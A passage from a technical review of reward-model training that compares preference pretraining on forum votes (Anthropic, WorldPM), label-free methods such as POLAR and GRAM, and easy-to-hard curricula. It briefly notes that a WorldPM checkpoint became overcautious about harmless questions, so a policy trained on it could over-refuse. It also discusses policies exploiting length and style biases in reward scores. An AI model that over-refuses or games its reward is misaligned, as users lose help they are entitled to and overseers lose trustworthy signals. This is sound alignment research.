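Reward models pretrained on Stack Exchange votes beat those pretrained on votes from the other two forums on every benchmark. Pretraining on its maths board alone worked about as well as using the whole network, even for general conversation. This suggests that votes on maths answers carry a fairly general signal about what makes an answer good, although the models may partly be learning to prefer longer answers, which tend to get more votes.

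For the filtered rows, they used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped every pair in which it scored the answer with fewer votes higher. This greatly changed the Quora results but barely changed those for Stack Exchange, where moderation is stricter. They still decided against filtering because they thought it would train the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences. To support this, they trained models on only the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. These models ranked most benchmark pairs the wrong way round. Training on the most strongly rejected pairs gave 15.8% accuracy on RewardBench, equivalent to 84.2% with the labels reversed. They took this as a sign that the rejected votes express real but opposite preferences. The experiment doesn't establish that, because pairs selected for disagreeing with a good reward model would produce the same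 result whether the voters were mistaken or just had different tastes.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relied much more on cleaning in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public data sets and kept 26 million. People checked a small part under strict rules, language models labelled more using those pairs as examples, and reward models then helped select from the rest. The resulting reward models, with at most 8 billion parameters, led the open models on seven benchmarks, and ablations indicate that both the cleaning and the volume of data contributed. A developer with that many clean pairs may have little need for a separate training stage on raw votes.

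Forum voters are also comparing answers written by people, which differs from judging a chatbot as its user. *WildReward* (2026) trains its reward models for a single pass on a closer source, ordinary users' interactions with language models. Askell and colleagues tried to make forum data somewhat more like chatbot use by replacing the rejected Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This improved transfer to two target tasks that contain model-written text, but made no consistent difference on five that do not. However, a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising machine-written text, which does not help when a policy has written both answers.

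### One pass, then a second run

Both groups trained for a single pass over the votes. This makes sense when pairs are plentiful and individual labels are noisy, because a second pass mostly lets the model memorise particular votes.

Askell and colleagues used batches of 512 pairs, while Wang and colleagues used about 10,000. The optimiser averages the gradients of all the pairs in a batch before each update, so a larger batch cancels more of the noise in single votes. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 7B model, results kept improving as the batch size rose from 2,500 pairs to 40,000. But every run lasted 256 steps, so the run with the smallest batch used 640,000 pairs and the run with the largest used about 10 million. The extra data could explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues settled on 10,000 because they had only 15 million pairs, and a batch of 40,000 would have allowed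 fewer than 400 updates.

The learning rate seems to matter less. The 7B model performed similarly at rates of 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001, and the researchers chose the middle one. They raised the rate gradually over the first tenth of training and then held it constant. A constant rate avoids the problem Luo and colleagues found with decaying schedules, which waste good data that arrive late in training.

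Fine-tuning is a separate run with its own settings. In the Anthropic recipe, preference pretraining uses one tenth of the learning rate of language-model pretraining, and fine-tuning uses one hundredth, with batches of 32 pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic kept both rates when it built its first full assistant. The low fine-tuning rate preserves what the model learned from the votes, but it also limits how far the target preferences can correct habits the model picked up from those votes.

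### What the extra stage gained at first

Askell and colleagues tested the recipe on language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using seven target data sets: human preferences between summaries, the HellaSwag common-sense test, and five sets of ethical judgements. With only 500 target pairs, preference pretraining raised average accuracy significantly in models above roughly a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 target pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Each test used held-out examples from the fine-tuning data set, so it did not measure how the reward models would do on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

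The form of the pairs mattered too. The obvious approach is to train on the ranking itself, with the higher-voted answer A above the lower-voted answer B. They got better results by turning each ranked pair into two binary ones:

"GOOD: A" above "BAD: A"

"BAD: B" above "GOOD: B"

In binary pretraining, the model learns which label suits each answer, without comparing answers to each other. Averaged over the target sets, binary pretraining gave accuracy 5% higher than ranked pretraining with 500 target pairs, and 2% higher with 5,000. These figures compare two kinds of preference pretraining, so they don't measure the gain over having no preference pretraining.

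Their explanation is that ranked pretraining gives the model a detailed ordering, which fine-tuning then has to undo if the target ordering is different. To test this on artificial data, they gave 676 two-letter symbols a random order of merit, pretrained reward models on increasingly scrambled versions of that order, and fine-tuned all of them on the true one. The more scrambled the first ordering, the more target pairs the model needed in fine-tuning. Past a certain amount of scrambling, the pretrained model did worse than one with no preference pretraining. Binary pretraining, which only marked symbols as belonging to the better or worse half, did about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. An early stage can therefore do harm if its preferences differ enough from the target ones, and training on less detailed preferences first reduces that risk.

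In their preference pretraining stage, Askell and colleagues combined the usual preference loss with a language-modelling loss, which trains the network to predict the text of the chosen answer. They also tried each loss alone. With only the preference loss, the extra stage helped when there were very few target pairs but did worse than no pretraining when there were more. With only the language-modelling loss, the result was about the same as without the extra stage. Only the combination gave a consistent gain. They suspected that the preference loss alone teaches shortcuts based on "trivial" features such as length and word frequency, and that having to predict text keeps the network sensitive to content. They did not test this explanation by measuring those features.

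The same experiment shows that the full method's benefit doesn't come merely from training on more forum text. The run with only the language-modelling loss trained on the chosen answers, without using the votes to compare answers, and gained nothing.

Their evidence on calibration is encouraging but limited. After pretraining on Stack Exchange and fine-tuning on summaries, all but the smallest reward models were very well calibrated on held-out summaries. They show no calibration curve for models that skipped preference pretraining, so the good calibration may not be due to it. The held-out summaries were also ordinary ones, not ones found by searching for high reward.

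The Anthropic researchers also averaged two reward models for summaries, one pretrained on Reddit votes and the other on Stack Exchange votes, hoping that different pretraining data would lead to different errors. Accuracy rose by only about 0.5%. That may understate the benefit, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can pick very different answers from a group of sixteen. The Anthropic researchers did not test the pair on that kind of selection.

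### Qwen and Yi adopt the two stages

Alibaba used preference pretraining for its first Qwen models, and *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives the reward model's accuracy after each stage. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62.7% to 74.8% on preferences between Qwen's own answers, but lowered it from 76.5% to 74.0% on Anthropic's basic set of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy on three other outside test sets hardly changed. This looks like mild forgetting. The final reward model was also less accurate, at 69.7%, on a test set that included answers from Qwen models after reinforcement learning, which are the sort of answers it has to score during policy training. The report has no results for a reward model that skipped preference pretraining, so we can't tell from these figures how much that stage contributed.

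Later developers kept the two stages but changed the first stage's data. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) uses public preference data sets in the first stage instead of raw votes. The developers trained a trial reward model on each data set and kept only the sets whose models did well on internal benchmarks. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* pretrains a reward model on text without preference labels and uses a fine-tuned WorldPM as one of its baselines.

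### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues tested whether preference pretraining keeps improving with scale the way language modelling does. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve outside test sets.

On adversarial tests, the loss fell steadily at every model size, roughly as a power law in the number of training pairs. These tests pair a good answer with a bad one that looks good. One inserts factual errors into an answer. Another, OffsetBias, uses polished rejected answers that contain errors or drift off topic. The falling loss is the most promising result for robustness, because a policy trained to maximize reward is likely to produce bad answers that look good. The test answers are fixed in advance, though, so they don't cover new ones the policy can produce during training.

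The 72B model improved on all six tests with objectively right answers, which covered maths, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. The 7B model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. The 1.5B model did not generalise to any of them. Training on more votes does not seem to make up for a base model that cannot tell whether an answer is right.

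Subjective tests, which used choices by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, showed no such trend. The loss either levelled off early or rose as training went on. Growing overconfidence can raise the loss without making the ranking worse, but it does not explain the whole pattern. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers refitted the scale of the scores for each test, which corrects general overconfidence, and also adjusted for style. The larger model then did better than the smaller one on most of the subjective tests, but more training still did not help. They suspect that Stack Exchange voters want something different from the people who made the subjective judgements.

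In the 72B run, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, while the gradient spiked. The paper's interpretation is that the model found a more general way to represent preferences. That may be right, but a single event in one run is weak evidence, and an unusual stretch of data or an instability in the optimiser could look similar.

Safety results were more mixed. The 72B model could still recognise harmful requests, but late in training it became more cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous. A policy trained against its scores could learn to refuse too often.

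### Length first, then content

Next came the question of which features the reward model was using. Wang and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For each held-out forum pair, one variable records which answer the model prefers and the other records which answer is longer. If n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ count the four possible combinations, then

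φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

The coefficient is 1 if the model always prefers the longer answer, 0 if its preference is unrelated to length, and −1 if it always prefers the shorter one. When the answers in each pair are in random order, the formula reduces to 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer.

People prefer the longer answer more often than not, so a positive correlation with length isn't a fault in itself. But the models' preferences correlated with length more strongly than the human votes did, so the models relied on length too much. The excess shrank with more training and with larger models. The same happened with Markdown formatting such as lists and bold text, though it correlated less strongly with both the votes and the models' scores.

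Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

Matching the voters' correlation is a fairly weak standard, because a reward model can meet it while still using length as a shortcut. Suppose voters chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, which gives φ = 0.20 for the votes. With the early accuracies, the model prefers the longer answer in 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% = 66% of pairs, so its φ is 0.33. If its accuracy rises to 73% on pairs where the shorter answer is better and stays at 82% on the rest, it prefers the longer answer in exactly 60% of pairs. Its φ then matches that of the voters, but it is still nine points less accurate when the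 shorter answer is better.

This is direct evidence that a reward model learns the easy feature first, which the image experiments of Wu and colleagues could only suggest. The loss function helps explain the later correction. Pairs in which voters chose the longer response hardly change the weights once the model ranks most of them correctly by a wide margin, so a growing share of the learning comes from pairs in which they chose the shorter one. This correction required enough varied pairs but no curriculum. A developer who stops training after a few hundred thousand votes may end up with a reward model that has learned to prefer longer responses but not yet when to prefer shorter ones.

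It could also reconcile the two projects. Wang and colleagues state that they follow Anthropic's binary approach, but the method they describe trains on plain better-or-worse pairs with only the Bradley-Terry loss, which Askell and colleagues found to transfer badly. If trivial features caused the poor transfer, far more pairs and larger models may have corrected it, as the language-modelling loss did in 2021. No experiment has compared the two remedies at the same scale.

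The reduced reliance on length also appeared when WorldPM chose among sampled answers. The researchers drew 256 answers per prompt from a 7B policy and had successive WorldPM checkpoints choose the best. Later checkpoints chose shorter answers, and the 72B reward model chose shorter ones than the 7B reward model. On Arena-Hard, where the AI judge is told to value conciseness, the quality of the chosen answers kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is not told this, the 72B model did best after only 600,000 pairs. A developer who used AlpacaEval to decide when to stop training would have stopped while the reward model still relied heavily on length.

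### After fine-tuning on the target preferences

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first stage has a lasting benefit by fine-tuning reward models on three public preference sets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). For each set, they trained one model starting from WorldPM and one without it. The table gives accuracy on OffsetBias, which clearly shows the effect on adversarial answers. The adjusted scores correct for length and formatting, using weights fitted to the test pairs. Policy training would use the raw scores.

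| Target pairs | Score | 7B without votes | 7B with votes | 72B without votes | 72B with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | adjusted | 78.87 | 86.60 | 83.14 | 89.76 |
| 7,000 | raw | 63.76 | 82.40 | 76.29 | 85.79 |
| 100,000 | adjusted | 81.68 | 82.94 | 87.29 | 88.05 |
| 100,000 | raw | 72.98 | 78.17 | 84.47 | 85.86 |
| 800,000 | adjusted | 83.43 | 85.69 | 87.89 | 87.47 |
| 800,000 | raw | 73.54 | 80.50 | 83.18 | 81.90 |

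The percentages in the paper are relative gains, so they are larger than the differences in accuracy. For instance, the rise from 78.87 to 86.60 is 7.7 percentage points but is listed as 9.8%.

As in 2021, the benefit is largest when target pairs are scarce. With 7,000 target pairs, pretraining on votes adds 7.7 points to the 7B model's adjusted score and 6.6 points to the 72B model's. With 800,000, the 7B model gains 2.3 points and the 72B model loses 0.4. Results on most other tests follow a similar pattern. On code questions from RM-Bench, pretraining on votes raises the 72B model's score from 60.8% to 69.3% with the smallest target set, and from 72.2% to 73.5% with the largest.

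The benefit for the 7B model is larger in the raw scores. With the smallest target set, its raw score rises by 18.6 points, but more than half of that gain disappears when the score is adjusted for style. Much of the benefit from the votes was therefore a weaker bias toward length and formatting. This part of the gain counts fully toward robustness, because a policy can exploit any style bias that remains in the raw score.

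More target data did not always make the model more robust. The 7B model pretrained on votes did better on OffsetBias after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs than after fine-tuning on 800,000. WorldPM had scored around 90% on this test before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second stage disrupts simple features learned in the first and pulls accuracy towards the level that the target data would produce alone, which would be another case of forgetting.

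In a comparison of checkpoints after 5, 10 and 15 million votes, most of the benefit was already present at 5 million. Accuracy on questions with verifiable answers kept improving after that, while the subjective results fluctuated.

The gains carried over to policies, at least on the usual benchmarks. When the 7B reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the Arena-Hard score rose from 65.9 to 70.3 with the smallest target set and from 72.4 to 74.6 with the largest. A reinforcement learning test compared two 72B reward models trained on the same internal preference data, only one of which started from WorldPM. A 32-billion-parameter policy trained with the WorldPM-based model scored 64.5 on internal code tests, compared with 56.6 with the other model, and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 73.5. AlpacaEval scores barely changed. These are final scores, so they do not show whether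 over-optimisation would set in later with one reward model than with the other.

### An outside test with a different result

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, compared WorldPM with an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the starting point for a reward model. The team fine-tuned both on 82,000 preference pairs, some human-labelled and some synthetic. WorldPM was better early in training, but with longer training Qwen caught up and finished slightly ahead, with 95.2% against 94.1% on RewardBench. Qwen's lead was widest on the hard chat questions, at 89.7% against 86.4%, although these include the kind of adversarial pair on which votes had seemed to help most.

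This fits the idea that preference pretraining mainly reduces the amount of target data needed. If so, it helps most when there are too few target pairs to reach the same result without it. But the two starting points may also have differed in instruction tuning, which can by itself add many points to a reward model's score, as Ahrabian and colleagues showed with Llama checkpoints. The published account describes WorldPM only as a further-trained Qwen2.5-72B, so the comparison may have been with an instruction-tuned model rather than one with no additional training.

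A one-point difference at 95% is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. The Nvidia researchers noticed that the reward model with the highest score did not always produce the best policy. They did not report training a policy against the WorldPM version, so the result weakens the case for preference pretraining but does not refute it.

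### Whether the votes have to come first

Each of these comparisons is between a reward model trained with the extra stage and one trained without it. In the WorldPM experiments, the model with the extra stage was trained on 15 million more pairs and received about 1,500 more updates. Its advantage is good evidence that forum votes contain useful information, but it does not show that the votes should come before the target preferences, because no run used the same votes in a different order.

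The appendices to the WorldPM paper vary the vote gap, topic, batch size, learning rate and filter, but include no mixed training. Askell and colleagues did not include mixed training either. Their comparisons of losses and of ranked versus binary pairs all keep the same sequence of stages.

If a developer mixed the two datasets by shuffling 7,000 target pairs into 15 million votes, only about one pair in 2,000 would reflect the target preferences, and the model would mostly reflect the forum. Repeating or upweighting the target pairs would fix that, but the staged run would then need the same exposure to them for the comparison to isolate the effect of order. With 800,000 target pairs the problem is much milder, since they would make up 5% of the mixture.

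Either result is plausible. Forum voters and target annotators seem to disagree about style, and Chen and colleagues found that order has its largest effects where data conflict. Ending on the target pairs should therefore help the reward model match the target annotators. But the 72B model lost some of its resistance to polished wrong answers during fine-tuning on the largest set, and keeping votes in the mixture to the end might have preserved that resistance. An inexpensive first experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of the existing WorldPM checkpoint, one on the 800,000 pairs alone and the other on the same pairs with a small share of votes mixed in. This would test whether to keep votes in the data during fine-tuning, though not whether they must come first.

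## Pretraining on text without preference labels

Forum votes are easy to collect, but they are still human judgements, and a reward model trained on them learns the forum's preferences. A first stage without labels would avoid this. A language model can learn from raw text by predicting the next word, but raw text has no scores to train a reward model on. Two methods from 2025 therefore use other training tasks. POLAR trains the reward model to recognise which answers come from the same language model, and GRAM trains it to write answers before it learns to judge them.

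### Recognising who wrote an answer

An ordinary reward model reads a prompt and an answer. The POLAR model described in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also reads a reference answer, and its score r depends on all three. To make a training example, the developers take the opening of a document and pick two language models at random from a pool. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B. With A₁ as the reference, the loss is

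loss = −log σ( r(prompt, A₁, A₂) − r(prompt, A₁, B) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with labels based on which model wrote each text instead of which text people preferred. No one has to judge the texts, so the data can grow as far as the computing budget allows. The pool of 184 models, 78 of which were checkpoints from a single training run, generated 3.6 trillion tokens. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took about a week on 912 GPUs.

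In the second stage, annotators rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, best, second) − r(prompt, best, third) )

POLAR justifies its first stage with the relation that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama. Any two policies imply a reward, so a network that measures how policies differ already measures some kind of reward. That is true, but the relation requires the probability of an answer under both policies. POLAR's network gets only a sample or two from each policy, which may reveal little about that policy.

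### Quality or style

An invented example shows why this might teach something useful. Suppose one policy gets a maths question right 90% of the time and another 30%, and they write in the same style. Take the training examples where the reference is right and exactly one of the other two continuations is right. In 73% of them, the right continuation comes from the policy that wrote the reference. The loss on these examples is lowest when the network scores the right continuation about 1 higher than the wrong one, so training can push the network to check the maths even though no label marks any answer as correct. The policies in the real pool ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so they must have differed a lot in ability.

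Suppose the two policies are equally accurate, but one writes lists 95% of the time and the other 5%. When the reference is a list and exactly one of the other continuations is too, that continuation comes from the policy that wrote the reference 95% of the time, and the best margin is 2.9. A formatting habit therefore produces almost three times the margin of a large gap in ability, because it identifies the policy more reliably. The first stage also doesn't teach the network that right answers are better. In the maths example, if the reference is wrong, the network learns to favour the wrong continuation.

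Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a model to score human captions of images above captions that a language model had written. The model scored 0.36 on a benchmark of human preferences, below chance, and when choosing among sampled captions it picked the ones with more invented details. The paper also proves that, in an idealised version of its loss, the best score is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the process that made the chosen examples and its probability under the process that made the rejected ones. Every difference between the two processes therefore affects the score, including author, length and style.

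POLAR is less exposed to this because each policy sometimes writes the reference and sometimes serves as the alternative, so no style is preferred overall. But the first stage alone produces a weak judge of human preferences. After pretraining, the 1.8-billion-parameter version predicted them 66.3% of the time, about the same as measuring the candidate's similarity to the reference with an OpenAI text-embedding model (65.5%). Fine-tuning on the human rankings raised its accuracy to 74.0%.

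### What the reference answer does

POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt it scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or one of two DeepSeek models wrote the reference for each of the 1.25 million prompts used in reinforcement learning. The policy is not given these references, but its reward depends on how closely its own answers match them. The table gives the 7B model's scores for answers to how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", when the reference says only that there are three.

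| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, reworded | −1.34 |
| Correct, after spelling out the word | −6.48 |
| Wrong, in the reference's wording | −9.52 |
| Wrong, reworded | −9.93 |

The scores reflect more than word matching, since every correct answer here scores higher than every wrong one. But spelling out the word lowers the score by 7 points, more than twice the further drop from there to a wrong answer. A second prompt asked for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A good summary unlike the reference scored −6.9, not far above the −7.7 for a near-copy of the reference that wrongly put dark wizards in the book.

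The reference should make over-optimisation harder, because an answer that exploits an error in the reward model will usually look unlike a normal one. It may also make it hard for the policy to surpass the models that wrote the references, and it rewards the policy for picking up their style. The published results are final benchmark scores, so they do not directly measure any of these effects.

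### How much the first stage contributed

The POLAR researchers trained two more reward models on the same human rankings, one without the first stage and one without both the first stage and the references. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 policy. The table gives the results for the 7B reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Policy's average on 20 benchmarks |
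|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 76.3 | 63.2 |
| No first stage | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| No first stage, no references | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| None (policy before training) | – | 56.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the references. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technology questions, compared with the best earlier reward models. On those questions, the version with neither references nor the first stage scores 54.8%, and adding references alone raises that to 77.4%.

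The first stage does seem to help when training a policy, adding 2.4 points to the policy's average score. A version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, with ten times as many parameters as POLAR, produced a policy that averaged 60.5, about the same as POLAR without its first stage. The gain is very uneven. The policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 57.9 to 68.7 and its Arena-Hard score from 55.0 to 63.3, while its average on knowledge tests rose by only 0.4. AI judges score the first two and respond to style, so the first stage may have made the reward model better at recognising good open-ended answers, or just better at pulling the policy towards the style of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. It probably did some of both. Simple imitation does not explain the gain, since fine-tuning the policy directly on the same reference answers left its average at 56.4.

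How many labels POLAR saves also depends on what it is compared with. It uses 150,000 ranked prompts, far fewer than WorldPM's 15 million votes, but the Skywork reward models among POLAR's baselines were trained on only 80,000 pairs.

### Writing two answers before judging them

GRAM is a generative reward model, but it writes no critique. It reads a prompt and two answers and predicts a single letter, A or B, for the better one. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, start from an instruction-tuned Llama model and first train it to write both answers itself. For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is

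loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the text. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the data hold the answers "Paris" and "It's Lyon", the model learns to produce one after the other, with no indication of which is right. In the second stage it sees the question with both answers and learns to predict the letter for "Paris".

Predicting a second answer from the first is meant to teach the model how answers to one question vary. But the first term, which is ordinary fine-tuning on answers, accounts for a good part of the benefit. Removing the whole first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while removing only the second term lowered it by 1.9.

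GRAM also scores a candidate against another answer. It processes the pair in both orders and averages the probability it assigns to the candidate's letter, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the other answer is the policy's most likely one. The reward measures improvement over what the policy would normally write, whereas POLAR's measures closeness to a different model's answer.

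### Smoothing the labels

In the second stage, GRAM uses label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong. Let m be the margin, which here is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its raw score for the other. The loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Since σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), the last logarithm equals log σ(m) − m, and the loss simplifies to

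loss = −log σ(m) + εm

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that grows with the margin m. The Bradley-Terry loss alone always falls as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. With the penalty, the negative gradient with respect to m is 1 − σ(m) − ε, which reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the value used in GRAM, that happens at a margin of 2.2, or a probability of 90%, and training reduces any larger margin, such as 4.

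In the earlier example with two pairs and two weights, smoothing would also remove the effect of order if training ran to convergence. Both margins would settle at 2.2, which is possible only with a length weight of zero and a correctness weight of 2.2. In real data, where the longer answer might win in 70% of pairs, length still helps predict the label after smoothing, so smoothing cannot be expected to remove shortcuts in general.

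Label smoothing's effect on confidence is easier to predict. A network that has memorised its training pairs will have very large margins, and smoothing limits them. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) points out that smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, including where it was justified. If people would agree with a label 75% of the time, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%. Smoothing can therefore correct an overconfident reward model but make a well-calibrated one underconfident. Wang, Gan and colleagues measured accuracy and policy quality but not calibration, so their results do not show which of these happened.

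### GRAM's results

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 400,000 training pairs, GRAM reached 85.1% on RewardBench, a test outside its training data. A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs scored 74.1%. A model that predicts the letter with neither the first stage nor smoothing scored 80.0%, so the generative format accounts for more than half of the gap. The published ablations for the 3-billion-parameter model separate the effects of the first stage and smoothing more cleanly.

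| RewardBench accuracy, 3B | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| First stage | 82.1 | 83.6 |

The first stage adds a little over 3 points and smoothing adds about 1.5, and the two gains are additive. The smoothing gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose ε partly by its results on RewardBench itself.

The first stage also helped when labels were scarce. A reward model trained on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries without the first stage was right 56.5% of the time. Training first on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of answers raised accuracy to 67.4% when those pairs excluded summaries and to 74.7% when they were all summaries. Unlabelled text from the target task is evidently worth collecting.

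The evidence on over-optimisation is better for GRAM than for POLAR. Wang, Gan and colleagues ran best-of-N with up to 244 answers per prompt and scored the selected answers with a separate reward model trained on other preferences. With the baseline reward models, quality by this measure began to fall at a KL divergence of about 3 nats, or roughly 54 answers per prompt. GRAM largely avoided the decline. In reinforcement learning, the quality of policies trained with the baselines fell early in training, while that of the policy trained with GRAM kept rising. The separate reward model was itself an 8B Llama model, so it may have shared some errors with the reward models being tested, but GPT-4 judging gave the same ranking. The trained policy's length-adjusted win rate under GPT-4 was 5.8% with the plain generative model, 7.9% with standard smoothing added and 11.1% with GRAM.

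Standard smoothing had raised the plain model's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points. Like POLAR's first stage, it hardly changed accuracy but clearly affected the policy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to score individual reasoning steps without annotations, also concludes that accuracy only partly indicates how useful a reward model is.

A successor, by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, uses unlabelled data to train a reward model that gives reasons with its verdicts.

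### Raw web text in 2026

Both methods need language models to write the answers. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) instead uses ordinary web pages about mathematics. It cuts each passage in two and trains the reward model to score the true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the batch. If a passage is cut partway through calculating the height of a room, the chosen continuation is the rest of that calculation, and a rejected one might be a paragraph about optics. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss over these comparisons plus a small penalty on the squared scores, which keeps the scores near zero.

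After training on 11 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 and up to 16.1 on its maths questions. These are the largest gains seen during training, and the model started close to guessing because its scoring layer was untrained. Its final score was 36.2. The best of the group's models, based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, reached 57.0, far below the 84.1 of Skywork's Llama 8B model.

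Fan and colleagues trained a 3B Llama policy against the Qwen-based reward model, which raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 42.0%. That is slightly above the 41.9% it reached with the Skywork 8B model. In a control that every such study should include, they also trained the policy against the same Qwen model with its scoring layer still random, and it reached 39.9%. So only about 2 of the 15 points gained came from what the reward model had learned from web text.

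The penalty on large scores gives clearer evidence about robustness. Without it, the reward model still gained 6.4 points on RewardBench 2, but in best-of-N on school maths problems its choices got worse as N grew, eventually falling below random selection. With the penalty, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off. The penalty is closely related to smoothing, which limits the margins between scores instead of the scores. Results from both suggest that very large scores learned from noisy comparisons are dangerous when a search selects for high scores.

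Fan and colleagues did not fine-tune on human preferences afterward, so their study shows what a reward model can learn from raw text but not whether training on raw text is a good first stage.

### Whether any of these tests isolates order

Each POLAR and GRAM ablation removes a stage or part of one, which also removes data or training steps, so none of them isolates the effect of order. That effect would be easier to test in GRAM. A developer could mix the writing and judging examples from the start, keep the same pairs and number of updates, and compare the result with the two-stage version. POLAR's stages could also be mixed because they share a loss, but this would dilute the ranked prompts, just as mixing a small target set into forum votes dilutes the target set.

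Li and colleagues varied the order of training examples within a single label-free stage. They trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to prefer a true caption to an altered copy, such as one with a red fence changed to blue. Sorting the altered captions from easy to hard, or from hard to easy, changed benchmark accuracy by at most 0.014. That is roughly what theory predicts for a linear learner, and it is weak evidence about how order affects training a whole network. Even for the linear layer, order may have effects that the benchmark misses. Two of their scoring layers, trained on different halves of the altered captions, tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details.

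## Ordering preference pairs from easy to hard

The stages described so far use different kinds of data. Developers can also order the examples within a single set of preference pairs, training the reward model on the easy ones first. They hope the model will learn what people value from clear cases before it trains on subtle or doubtful ones. To do this, they first have to decide which pairs are easy.

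### Measuring how hard a pair is

The most direct measure of a pair's difficulty is the annotator's own confidence. OpenAI's data set of human judgements on summaries records it on a scale from 1 to 9. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an ordinary reward model both agreed with the human labels less often when the annotators had been unsure. Confidence is easy to collect along with the label, but few data sets include it.

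An existing reward model can supply the missing measure of difficulty. It scores both answers, and a larger distance between the scores, |r(y₁) − r(y₂)|, indicates an easier pair. Lin, Li and colleagues found that this distance rose with human confidence when they used a strong 70B reward model. The method requires running a large model on every pair, and the resulting order reflects that model's errors. If the model overrates long answers, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length will look easy.

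The reward model being trained can also supply the scores. In a four-stage version, it scores all the pairs before the first stage, the remaining three quarters before the second and the remaining half before the third, which adds up to 2¼ passes over the data. The first ranking comes from a model that has learned little or nothing about preferences, but it still reflects which pairs are hard for this particular model. That seems to matter, since Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that a 7B model did slightly worse with a ranking from 3B models than with one from models of its own size.

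Gao and colleagues rank pairs by their loss when held out of training. They split the data in half, train a model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They do this three times, and training the six models takes as much compute as three passes over the full data. The ranking had a correlation above 0.92 with a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a model always ranks the pair correctly. Models also learned held-out pairs in much the same order across random seeds and training subsets, so difficulty is a fairly stable property of a pair.

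These measures can give opposite rankings to a mislabelled pair. Suppose the model scores the rejected answer 4 points above the chosen one. The distance between the scores is 4, so the pair counts as easy and goes into the first stage. Its loss is also about 4, which is among the highest in the set, so a schedule based on loss would put it in the last stage.

Some data sets already include a language model's rating of each answer. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measure a pair's difficulty by subtracting one rating from the other, which takes no extra computing. The ratings are coarse, though, and about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point.

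### Subtle differences and wrong labels

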